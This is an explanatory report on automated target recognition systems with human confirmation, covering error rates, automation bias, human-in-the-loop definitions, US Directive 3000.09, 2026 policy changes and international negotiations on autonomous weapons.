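# Automated target recognition with human confirmation: design, operator override and biased decisions

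## What it means for a person to confirm a machine's target

Automatic target recognition is software that finds objects in sensor data, such as radar images or drone video, and labels them as possible military targets. Some systems act on these labels without human confirmation. Others show each label to a person, who confirms it, rejects it or asks for more information before anything further happens. Designers, testers, legal reviewers and overseers count on that person to catch the machine's mistakes, so they need to know what a confirmation consists of and when it is a reliable check.

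Suppose a drone films a road outside a town. The recognition software, or recogniser, compares the image with its data on military vehicles, draws a box round a truck and labels it a missile launcher. The truck is now a candidate, an object that the recogniser has flagged for an operator to review. If the operator confirms the candidate, they are agreeing that the truck is a missile launcher. If they reject it, they are denying that, and the candidate is dropped from consideration. They can also ask for another look, perhaps from a different angle or with a different kind of camera, which leaves the question open until the new image arrives. A confirmed candidate goes to a commander, who can accept the label and still decide not to attack.

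### Recognising a truck and judging an attack

The recogniser detects that something stands out from the background, classifies it as a broad kind of thing (a truck and not a car) and identifies it as a particular type, here a missile launcher. An operator can check all of this against an image, but it doesn't establish whether anyone may lawfully attack the truck. In *Automatic Target Recognition*, a study for the US Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, Dougherty (2005) reserved "targeting" for a strictly human decision, in which someone designates an object as a target, perhaps one that a recogniser picked out, and chooses what to do to it. Dougherty's chart of the steps from finding a target to striking it gives the recogniser no direct role in the targeting step.

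That decision falls under international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has a mandate from states to protect people in armed conflict. Its *FAQ artificial intelligence in military domain* names three principles that any use of force must follow, with or without AI.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. A recogniser's label gives an operator only part of the information needed to do this. A missile launcher is a military objective almost by its nature, but a pickup truck becomes one only through its location, purpose or use. A soldier who has surrendered is no longer a lawful target, even if the recogniser identified the uniform correctly.

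Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. A machine's label of "truck" doesn't include who is near the truck or how much military advantage destroying it would bring, and the proportionality judgment depends on both.

The rules on precautions in attack require those who plan and carry out attacks to take constant care to spare civilians, and to do everything feasible to verify the target and limit the harm. Asking for another look is one such precaution. An operator who can only confirm or reject a target cannot ask for one, even though the law may require it.

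The ICRC argues in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that people must make these determinations and remain accountable for them. A machine may carry out technical tasks, but the law binds its users. Lyngaas notes in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limit on where AI may contribute to them. Gary Corn, a former US military lawyer, told Lyngaas that after a mistake such as the February 2026 US strike that hit an Iranian elementary school, investigators ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence, including the output of any AI system behind it. AI's role in that strike, if any, was then unclear.

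### At the weapon and in the targeting cell

The recogniser may sit on the weapon or vehicle, with its operator in a cockpit, in a turret or at a drone's control screen. The Apache Longbow attack helicopter carried one of the few recognisers that had reached service by 2005. Dougherty listed the reasons a recogniser is hard to check in a manned attack aircraft. Time is short, displays are small, and the crew is doing several things at once under stress. The sensors are poorer than a reconnaissance aircraft's, and little data can reach the crew from outside. The crew is also legally responsible for obeying the rules of engagement.

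A targeting cell is a staff of analysts and officers who work away from the weapon to assemble and vet targets. They may use a decision support system, which is software that gathers, ranks or recommends but does not apply force. Examples in *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* include systems that propose targets, estimate the collateral damage of an attack or suggest a course of action.

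One such system is the US military's Maven Smart System, built on Palantir software. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), distinguishes the platform from the recogniser that feeds it. Maven is the wider Pentagon programme, and its computer-vision models find and label objects in satellite images and drone video. The Maven Smart System is the map-based screen that shows those labels as yellow boxes beside other intelligence. In 2024, one US command's version drew on 179 data sources. Analysts review and validate the labels. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user can then select a detected target, compare the available means of striking it, order the strike and watch the result. US forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first day of the Iran war. In October 2026, a new licence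 opened it to every command in the Marine Corps, as Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.

Both settings make it harder to separate confirming a label from authorising an attack. In a cockpit, one person may do both within seconds. In a targeting cell, different people can do each, but the two acts are only a few steps apart on the same screen, and the person who orders the strike may never have seen the image the analyst validated.

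### Why the person stayed

Researchers in the 1990s and early 2000s kept a person in the process largely because recognisers were not good enough to work without one. In *Human system interface (HSI) issues in assisted target recognition (ASTR)*, Kuperman (1997) described an emerging consensus that recognisers should assist people for the near and middle term, given the strengths and limits of each. In *Evaluating the benefits of assisted target recognition*, Eckstein and Irvine (2001) observed that systems for reading reconnaissance images generally needed a person to validate the recogniser's results, and demonstrated procedures for comparing image analysis with and without the recogniser's help. Dougherty (2005) concluded that a recogniser could aid but not replace the judgment of pilots and image analysts.

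Much of the case rested on error rates. A recogniser can raise a false alarm by flagging something that isn't the target, or miss a target by failing to flag it. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other, because the recogniser scores each object and somebody has to choose the threshold for flagging it. Dougherty explained this with an imaginary detector of boys that measures only height. If it flags everyone over six feet three, it finds 5% of the boys and flags no girls. If the threshold is two inches lower, it finds 20% of the boys and flags 1% of the girls. If the threshold is low enough to find 99% of the boys, it also flags 90% of the girls. A detection rate is therefore useful only if the developer also gives the false alarm rate.

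The radar recognisers of the time behaved the same way. Independent testers ran several developers' algorithms on data the developers had not seen, covering 12 targets and 15 other vehicles. The algorithms labelled half of the non-target vehicles as targets at a setting that found 90% of the targets, and a tenth at a setting that found only 50%.

An operator looking at a flagged truck needs to know how likely the flag is to be right. This is measured by predictive value, the share of flagged candidates that the recogniser has identified correctly. It depends heavily on the base rate, the share of observed objects that are targets. The following examples use the 2005 rates at the more sensitive setting and ignore confusion between target types. If 10 of 100 vehicles are targets, the recogniser flags 9 of them and 45 of the other 90 vehicles, so 9 of the 54 flags, or 17%, are right. If 50 of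 the 100 are targets, the same software flags 45 of them and 25 others, so 64% of the flags are right. With 10 targets, switching to the stricter setting raises the share of right flags to 5 in 14, or 36%, but misses half the targets.

Dougherty also reported that, among non-target vehicles about the size of a target, the algorithms called 90% targets. A recogniser that flags nine in ten missile launchers and nine in ten civilian trucks of similar size does not help an analyst tell them apart.

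These rates are historical and do not measure how well recognisers perform in 2026. But wherever civilian trucks far outnumber launchers, even a small rate of false alarms can still fill an operator's screen with wrong candidates. Each improvement in recognisers weakens the argument from error rates for keeping a person, but it does not affect the ICRC's argument, which concerns who must make a legal judgment and answer for it.

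### Two senses of a biased decision

Automation bias is a fault in how a person uses the machine. The ICRC describes it as a tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other available information casts doubt on it, and considers it especially strong under the stress typical of armed conflict. In the truck example, the operator notices bales of hay on the truck's bed but, because of the box, still confirms the target as a missile launcher.

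A recogniser can also err more on some people, objects or places than on others. The ICRC warns that error rates may differ by age, gender, ethnicity and disability, and they can also vary with the type of vehicle and landscape. Dougherty found that most development and testing of recognisers had failed to explore how well they rejected non-targets, and called training on examples of non-target vehicles the surest way to reduce these errors. A recogniser trained on many tanks and few tractors is more likely to mistake a tractor for a tank than the reverse, which puts farmers at risk. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *‘Constant care’ must be taken to address bias in military AI*, argue that this kind of bias takes subtler forms than policy debates suggest, and that it may affect compliance with distinction, proportionality and especially precautions.

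Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) raises both discrimination by the machine and over-reliance by the operator, and warns that the discrimination is often difficult to detect. When both faults are present, the operator approves candidates that the machine has wrongly identified. The two faults need different remedies. Teaching operators to be sceptical does little about a recogniser that mislabels one region's vehicles, because an operator who sees candidates one at a time cannot see the pattern. Correcting the recogniser does not stop an operator from relying on it too much.

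### In the loop and on the loop

Officials often answer concerns about automated targeting by saying that a human is "in the loop". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) matches this phrase and two related ones to US policy categories. With a person in the loop, a weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a person on the loop, the weapon can select and engage targets itself, but an operator monitors it and can halt it. With a person out of the loop, the weapon needs no further human action after someone activates it.

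*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a person in the loop from a person on the loop by their causal role rather than their position. The process produces no decision unless the person in the loop acts, whereas a person on the loop can change or stop a process that runs by default. Engineers similarly distinguish consent, where nothing happens until the operator agrees, from veto, where the system goes ahead unless the operator stops it. An operator who is distracted for a minute prevents the attack under consent but permits it under veto, even though the two can look like neighbouring settings on a scale of automation.

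The same hardware can run with a person in the loop or on the loop. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, but according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, the operator must make the final call on whether to engage, which puts a person in the loop. US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. A Pentagon official told CNN, however, that a human operator has always been there.

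Neither "in the loop" nor "on the loop" shows that a person controls anything. Under Baum and Laux's definition, an operator whose sign-off is required is in the loop even if they confirm every candidate without looking. Baum and Laux accept this, and treat the right position as typically necessary but not sufficient for effective oversight. *Humanwashing* (2026) traces part of the confusion to the word "loop". Keeping a colleague in the loop means passing on information, whereas a control loop gives the person in it a way to act. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a work on detecting loss of control over AI, cites reports of officers who approved a targeting system's outputs in as little as twenty seconds, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic. Those officers were in the loop, but a supervisor on the loop with good information and time to think might well prevent more wrongful attacks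 than they could.

### What makes a confirmation count

At a congressional hearing in September 2026, the Ukrainian AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that an approval button alone does not demonstrate control, because the person making the final decision may lack the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Baum and Laux call for capacities, information and authority. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as a problem of organisation first and interface design second, and calls for clear roles, competence, authority and information. These sources offer argument and testimony more than measurement, but they support the same conclusion, that a meaningful confirmation needs independent evidence, an understanding of the recogniser,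 enough time, and the authority to refuse.

Independent evidence is evidence other than the label and the image that produced it. Baum and Laux distinguish a person who forms a judgment alongside a machine from one who forms it through the machine. Their example of the first is a radiologist who reviews the scan that the software flagged and also considers the patient's history. An operator who sees only a truck with a box drawn around it can judge whether the label is plausible, but needs a second sensor, an earlier image of the same road or a report from someone nearby to find out whether it is true. The ICRC's worry about a "human rubber stamp" is that someone will launch an attack based on the system's output alone, without weighing the other information reasonably available.

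Understanding the recogniser means knowing what it tends to confuse and the conditions in which it has been tested. Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics who spoke at the same hearing, warned that small changes in input can make statistical systems produce very different outputs, which is not how people expect software to fail. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training on cases where the machine is known to be wrong, and showing the overseer its confidence and limits at the moment of decision.

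The operator needs enough time to give the third answer, which is to ask for another look and wait for the result. Extra time helps only if the operator has something to check. Mysyshyn doubted that a person supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and step in before harm occurred, and cited Ukraine, where AI has shortened some decisions from hours to minutes.

Analysts can have formal authority to refuse a target and still be discouraged from using it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds the practical test that overriding must not harm an operator's career when performance is measured by throughput, and *Signals in the Noise* lists a culture that rewards speed over verification among the things that reduce oversight to a formality. If a commander asks at the end of a shift why one analyst rejected twice as many candidates as the others, but never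 asks why another rejected none, the analysts will soon learn that confirming is safer for them than rejecting.

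## Which decisions the machine may make and which it must leave to a person

An analyst can reject only the decisions shown on screen. Before a candidate appears there, software may have chosen where to point the camera, which images to discard, how to label the rest and which labels to show first. Designers delegate some of these decisions to software deliberately and others without noticing. An evaluator who doesn't list them may approve a careful confirmation step without realizing that nobody supervised the steps before it.

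### Dividing the work by function

Designers often divide decisions between machine and person using a scheme that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. The scheme splits a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. The designer picks a level of automation for each function on a ten-step scale. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person consents, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 10 it decides and acts while ignoring the person.

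Under this scheme, no single number describes how automated a system is. A drone may fly its search pattern without help and still need a person for every step towards an attack. The table shows one way to divide the work between a person and the recogniser that labelled a truck a missile launcher. The third function appears as "recommending" because this machine may propose a choice but not make it.

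| Function | The machine may | The person keeps | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Film the roads in an area that a person has set, and fetch earlier images of them | The choice of area, and the power to send the camera back | The camera never films the farm that the truck came from |
| Analysing | Find vehicles, label them and state a confidence for each label | The check of each label against other evidence | The label "missile launcher" lands on a truck carrying hay |
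| Recommending | Put candidates in order for review and suggest another look | The answer to each candidate, and the choice of which ones go to the commander | The screen shows only the evidence that fits the label |
| Acting | Halt an attack when the commander's conditions no longer hold | The commander's authorisation, and the power to cancel it | The truck parks beside a house after the commander has authorised the attack |

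The early functions limit what people can consider later, though they look harmless and designers tend to automate them first. An essay in War on the Rocks calls this the "triage trap", in which the software determines which options a commander sees. A commander with full authority over the function in the last row of the table can still choose only among the candidates that the functions in the second and third rows let through.

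The ten-step scale runs in a single line from person to machine, which wrongly implies that more automation always means less human control. A machine that fetches earlier images does more of the work without reducing the operator's control, and it lets the operator see, for example, that the same truck carried hay down the same road last week.

In the last row, the machine may stop an attack but not start one, because nobody can undo a wrongful strike. A wrongful halt can also be serious, especially for soldiers who were counting on the strike, but the commander can usually reconsider it. Some targeting experts want more automation that restrains attacks. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, one of their ideas is to check each target automatically against public sites such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review.

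### Five tests for handing over a decision

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens advised designers to decide what to automate by considering first the effect on the people doing the work, then the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors. Their scheme was general and did not address the law of armed conflict. A targeting system must also leave room for legal judgments that no reliability figure can replace. The five questions below cover both the scheme's criteria and these legal judgments. No treaty or policy lists the questions as a set, but they can help organise a design review. An unclear answer to any of them is a reason to leave the decision with a person.

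1. Is the object military by nature, so that its type says most of what there is to know about its status?
2. Are the surroundings stable, and has anyone tested the recogniser in them?
3. Can a person check the label, with real evidence and in the time available?
4. Can someone undo an error?
5. Would waiting for a person cost lives?

| | Incoming missile | Tank in open country | Dual-use building | Person |
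|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military by nature | Yes | Yes | No | Appearance does not settle it |
| Stable, tested surroundings | Often, away from civil air traffic | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely |
| A person can check | Seldom in time | Usually | The building, but not easily its use | Sometimes, with time and context |
| Error can be undone | No | No | No | No |
| Delay costs lives | Yes, within seconds | Only if it is attacking | Rarely | Sometimes, in close combat |

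The fourth row is the same for every target because an attack cannot be undone, but the question is still useful for distinguishing between functions. A wrong label does no harm if a person finds it in time, so the case for automating labels is stronger than the case for automating fire, whatever the target.

The tests conflict when a missile is incoming. A ship's crew may have only seconds, so waiting costs lives, but the lack of time also stops anyone from checking the label, and a mistake may kill the crew of a friendly aircraft. In 2003, during the Iraq war, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that the system had classed as a missile, killing both crew members. Militaries handle this conflict by having a person decide earlier. As War on the Rocks notes, automated air defences complete engagements without a person only in a narrow range of circumstances, using parameters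 that a person set in advance. Someone still decides when to switch the system on, which area of sky it covers and what kind of object it may attack. This arrangement is much safer over open ocean than beside an airport.

Even though a tank in open country does well on the tests, there is no reason to skip the human check if somebody can check the label and nobody suffers from the wait. The crew may have abandoned the tank or may be surrendering, and neither would change its shape. If the tank is shelling a village, people will die during the delay. The designer should then first try to save time elsewhere, for instance by having the second image and the record of nearby civilians ready before the operator asks for them.

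Dual-use buildings serve both soldiers and civilians, as when a power station supplies a barracks and a hospital. Even if a recogniser identifies such a building perfectly, that doesn't settle whether attacking it is lawful, because the building's legal status depends on its use. A lawful attack may also be unwise. British targeting doctrine, according to War on the Rocks, has a legal adviser consider whether forces could lawfully strike and a policy adviser consider whether they should.

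The essay's example is an enemy commander in a compound near an important cultural site. A strike would be lawful, but the commander is also in secret contact with a faction exploring a ceasefire, and is about to leave for an unknown destination. Waiting may mean losing the chance to strike. That differs from waiting while a missile closes on a ship, and a reviewer should not apply the fifth test to it. The distinction is imperfect because the commander may kill again, but a staff officer has time to weigh that risk, unlike the crew of a ship under missile attack.

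People are the hardest targets to judge. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, gives the example of a child crouched by a road, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Telling these apart requires knowing the context and judging the child's intent. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but rejects them for ground combat among civilians.

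The evidence in Ramos's essay is awkward for both sides. In Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts, snipers with high-power scopes and a machine-gun team in Ramos's Ranger platoon all pointed to an approaching enemy. Ramos authorised the platoon to fire, but they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos grants that software combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome, so the essay cannot rely on the claim that people make fewer mistakes than machines. Its case is based on what the decision requires and on Ramos having told the commander at once whose decision it was.

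When the tests conflict, the fifth deserves the most suspicion, because almost any delay in war can be described as costing lives. A military that has built its operations around speed will conclude that all of its delays cost lives. To make a sound case for delegation under that test, it must specify whose lives are at risk, from what, and within how many seconds.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

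The main US rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It sorts weapons into types and requires senior officials to approve some of them, but it does not ban autonomous weapons.

In the directive's terms, a weapon with a person in the loop is semi-autonomous, and one with a person on the loop or out of it is autonomous. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select an individual target or a specific group of targets. Under the glossary's definition, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. A weapon told to attack any tank of a given model in a valley is therefore autonomous, because the operator has described a class of object without selecting a target.

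A weapon that carried the recogniser in the first table would count as semi-autonomous. The definition covers systems that find and identify potential targets and cue them to an operator, provided the operator keeps control over selecting them. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three of the department's most senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. Weapons intended only for semi-autonomous use are exempt from both approvals because an operator selects their targets.

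The directive requires interfaces for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be readily understandable to trained operators, show the system's status and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must also certify that operators have the training to exercise judgment. But the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon sets no minimum time or evidence for selecting a target, so a weapon still meets it if the operator approves the machine's suggestions without checking them.

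Some autonomous weapons are also exempt from senior review. The clearest case is an operator-supervised system that defends a ship or staffed base against sudden or massed attacks, provided it targets equipment rather than people. This exemption is consistent with the result of applying the five tests to the incoming missile. A similar exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels is harder to justify on those tests, since there may be no one aboard to save. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

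The directive covers only weapons, so it seems to exclude a stand-alone decision support system in a targeting cell, although such a system may shape more attacks than any single weapon does. It also applies only to the Defense Department. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

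### New doctrine and new proposals in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon made an unannounced revision to its doctrine on how US forces choose targets. Bloomberg obtained the text, and The Straits Times carried Bloomberg's report. According to the doctrine, a human in the loop initiates actions in current practice. The doctrine envisions a change to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. The change to human monitoring would be a move from level 5 to level 6 or higher on the ten-step scale, depending on whether the person monitoring can stop the action in time.

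The same document warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. Its passage on AI initiating actions comes in a chapter about the future, so it indicates a future direction and does not authorise any particular weapon.

President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The update must ensure that the military adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump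 Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That requirement is weaker than human judgment over each use of force, because a commander can order a machine to select its own targets.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. No news of a revised directive had emerged by early December, but one may exist, since the Pentagon changed its targeting doctrine quietly. Designers and legal reviewers should ask for the current text before they rely on the 2023 version.

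Congress has a competing draft. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI into its version of the annual defence bill. It would write the directive's review process into law and give the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" some content. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems would have to:

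- allow an operator to supervise, intervene and take manual control;
- give the people in control adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, and would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Each of these provisions is specific enough for an evaluator to check, unlike the word "appropriate". The committee nonetheless largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft would make the Pentagon's office for operational testing responsible for assuring performance, but the department has proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds. The text will be binding only if it is included in the final act.

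How rules are enforced may matter as much as how they are worded. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Four of the 10 officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the division that teaches those tenets had filled three of its 10 authorised posts. The sample was small and some projects were at an early stage, so the survey cannot show how common these gaps are.

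On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to work towards establishing a dedicated autonomous warfare command by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

Britain has moved in a similar direction. Its 2022 policy on AI in defence calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which leaves about as much room for interpretation as the American phrase. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises the country's newer targeting plans over human control, civilian casualties and the Ministry of Defence's failure to record civilian harm. Without such records, the ministry cannot find out whether handing a decision to a machine has made civilians safer.

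### What states have agreed

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is one of two international texts that address automation bias directly. The United States launched it in 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it, though it is not legally binding. They undertake to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits, and so reduce the risk of automation bias. They also undertake to minimise unintended bias in the systems themselves. Because the declaration relies on training to address automation bias, it leaves operators to compensate for the time pressure and screen design the military imposes.

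The other text is a draft by government experts who meet in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The draft also includes measures against automation bias. Outlook India (2026) reports that states in these talks agreed in September 2026 on the basic elements of a definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

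The treaty's members met in November to decide what to do with that work. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on rules, but the treaty works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision, and the proposal failed. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States, among others. The conference instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, stressed to reporters that a binding protocol remains possible, according to Anews.

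For now, designers have no new international rule to meet, only the existing law of armed conflict. Systems in which a person confirms each target may fall outside whatever the experts produce, because the talks mainly concern weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention. One confirmation per target is enough to take a system out of that category, just as it exempts a weapon from senior review in Washington. The measures against automation bias are still relevant to these systems because they affect how well the person confirms.

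### Binding limits, flexible judgment or faster machines

One of the three main positions in these debates, held by the Red Cross and the states that want a treaty, is to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict the rest. Their best argument is that someone who activates a weapon with a general target profile may not know which object it will strike, or when. Civilians may arrive or a soldier may surrender before it strikes. The law requires a judgment about the circumstances of an attack, but the user has made that judgment before those circumstances exist. In October, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations.

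Opponents reply that existing law already forbids attacks that fail to distinguish soldiers from civilians, whatever the weapon. India, for example, would regulate the use and effects of such weapons but opposes a blanket prohibition on military AI. Opponents can add that a treaty without the leading developers of these weapons would mostly restrain those who were not building them. The first reply does not settle the dispute, which is over how anyone can apply the existing rules when the machine picks the target. The second raises a serious practical problem that the agreement in Geneva did nothing to solve.

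Many of the same states and campaigners ask for "meaningful human control", while the United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment". Meaningful control requires that some person always have real control over the use of force. But the appropriate level of judgment can be very low for a given weapon, provided that people exercised judgment when they designed it, tested it and decided where to use it.

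The American position is strongest in the case of a ship under missile attack, where asking a sailor to approve each interception would add a step but no useful judgment. Someone already exercised that judgment when they set the zone and the kind of target, and under a flexible standard that earlier decision counts. But someone must also decide what the standard requires in each case, and the officials who decide what is appropriate work for the department that wants the weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving the standard's wording as ambiguous in the new directive as it had been in the 2012 version.

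"Meaningful" is just as hard to measure. An evaluator can't test either phrase until someone turns it into requirements for time, evidence and authority. With those requirements written, the two sides may agree on whether a machine may decide to fire at an incoming missile but still disagree on whether it may decide to fire at people.

Others argue that faster or more accurate machines would protect civilians better than slow and tired humans. The Ranger platoon's mistake supports this view, as does the new doctrine's observation that AI may quickly compare data from several platforms to corroborate a report. A War on the Rocks essay goes further and proposes a live "red team", an AI system that challenges each recommended target on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. The essay accepts that militaries cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, but calls for redesigning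 it rather than abandoning it.

These are good reasons to use AI in targeting, but nearly all of them support using it to check, compare and flag problems, none of which requires authority to attack. The main exception is interception, where speed itself saves the people under fire. In other cases, identifying an object more accurately does not settle whether to attack it.

A military also partly chooses its own tempo. The essay divides a day by a thousand strikes, the widely cited rate in the war with Iran, and gets about 86 seconds per targeting decision. That assumes one team makes the decisions in sequence. Each decision could take longer if several teams worked in parallel or the commander ordered fewer strikes. A military that sets a pace no reviewer can match, and then cites that pace as grounds for removing the reviewer, is responsible for both the pace and the removal.

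### Asking how a system infers and fails

Under all three positions, the measure of a system is how much it does without a person. Joseph Chapa, the scholar of military ethics who testified to Congress in September, proposes also asking how the system draws its inferences, how it fails, and whether anyone can audit it. Two equally autonomous weapons can differ greatly in these respects. One may fire at anything that approaches above a set speed, so an engineer can list in advance what would cause it to make errors. Another may match camera images against patterns learned from thousands of photographs, and its makers may discover what it misidentifies only after it has done so.

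Chapa's questions also apply to systems with a confirmation step, which people tend to accept without further scrutiny when they ask only about autonomy. An operator who knows how a recogniser fails has some idea what to look for, and an investigator who can audit it can find out why it flagged the truck. These questions do not replace the older one about autonomy, because a transparent and well-tested machine may still be deciding something that a person should decide.

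A Russian drone strike that killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 shows why both kinds of question matter. According to Outlook India's summary of a New York Times investigation, human operators directed the drone towards the station, and the drone's AI then selected the specific target, which investigators believe was a set of propane tanks. In the wreckage, investigators found a small Nvidia computer and software that appeared to use visual recognition. The account comes from Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators, and Russia has not confirmed it.

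By this account, no person chose the specific object. Whether the drone counts as autonomous depends on whether the target was the station, which a person selected and the software only guided the drone to in its last moments, or the tanks, which the machine selected. Ukraine says its own new interceptor drones work differently, with the operator selecting the incoming drone and ordering the engagement, which the interceptor then carries out.

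Chapa's questions are more useful for analysing the strike than the label is. Investigators had to work out from debris how the drone recognised its target, and nobody outside Russia can say what else it might have mistaken for a propane tank. But the worst decision may have been the human one. A confirmation step would have required an operator to look at the tanks, and anyone near them, before the drone struck. If the operators meant to hit a petrol station with civilians at it, they would have confirmed the strike, and the step would not have saved anyone.

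## Finding out where the recogniser can be relied on

Evaluators of a system with a confirmation step can learn how its recogniser fails by testing it before anyone uses it. If they record the conditions in which it worked, operators will know when to give weight to its labels and when to disregard them.

### From an image to a candidate

A recogniser usually works in two passes. The first finds spots in the image that may be objects, and the second compares each spot with stored information about each type of object. In the radar systems that Dougherty reviewed, this information was most often a library of templates, or sample images of each vehicle under many conditions. Newer recognisers use a neural network, which developers adjust on labelled images until its outputs match the labels. Training one algorithm for the Pentagon's Maven programme might take 10,000 images, according to *Point,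 click, destroy* (2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book about the programme.

The second pass typically produces a score for each type in the library. Suppose the truck on the road scores 0.83 for missile launcher, 0.12 for fuel tanker and 0.05 for bus. The software labels it with the highest-scoring type, and the truck appears on the operator's screen as a candidate only if that score is above a threshold. The software can label a hay truck correctly only if the developers put hay trucks in the library.

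Early Maven software assessed each frame of a video separately, so the box marking an object could appear, vanish and return while the object stayed in view. Manson told Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that analysts found the flicker distracting and soon stopped using the software.

The threshold also determines how much work reaches the operators. In the 2005 radar tests, a setting that found 90% of the targets produced about one false alarm per square kilometre from background clutter alone, while a setting that found 50% produced about one per 50 square kilometres. Dougherty's worked examples use an aircraft that searches 4,000 square kilometres an hour. At those rates, the aircraft would raise about 4,000 false alarms an hour at the sensitive setting and about 80 at the strict one. No team could properly check 4,000 candidates an hour, but at the strict setting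 half the targets never reach an operator.

Dougherty noted that the developer chooses the threshold or, in well-designed systems, the user does. An overseer should know who chose it, who can change it during an operation, and whether the system logs changes. A commander who wants more targets can get them by lowering the threshold, even if the recogniser has not improved.

### How many candidates are right

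Suppose 1,000 vehicles use the roads the drone watches, and 20 of them are missile launchers. The recogniser detects 90% of the launchers and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other vehicles. It therefore flags 18 launchers, misses 2, and flags 49 of the other 980 vehicles. An operator who confirmed all 67 flagged vehicles as launchers would be right about 27% of them.

The table compares this with two other settings of the same imaginary recogniser.

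| Setting | Launchers flagged | Launchers missed | Other vehicles flagged | Candidates that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser: 95% detection, 15% false alarms | 19 | 1 | 147 | 11% |
| Original: 90% detection, 5% false alarms | 18 | 2 | 49 | 27% |
| Stricter: 60% detection, 1% false alarms | 12 | 8 | 10 | 55% |

The right setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how many candidates the operators can check. Careful checks of 166 candidates may lead to fewer wrongful attacks than hurried checks of 67.

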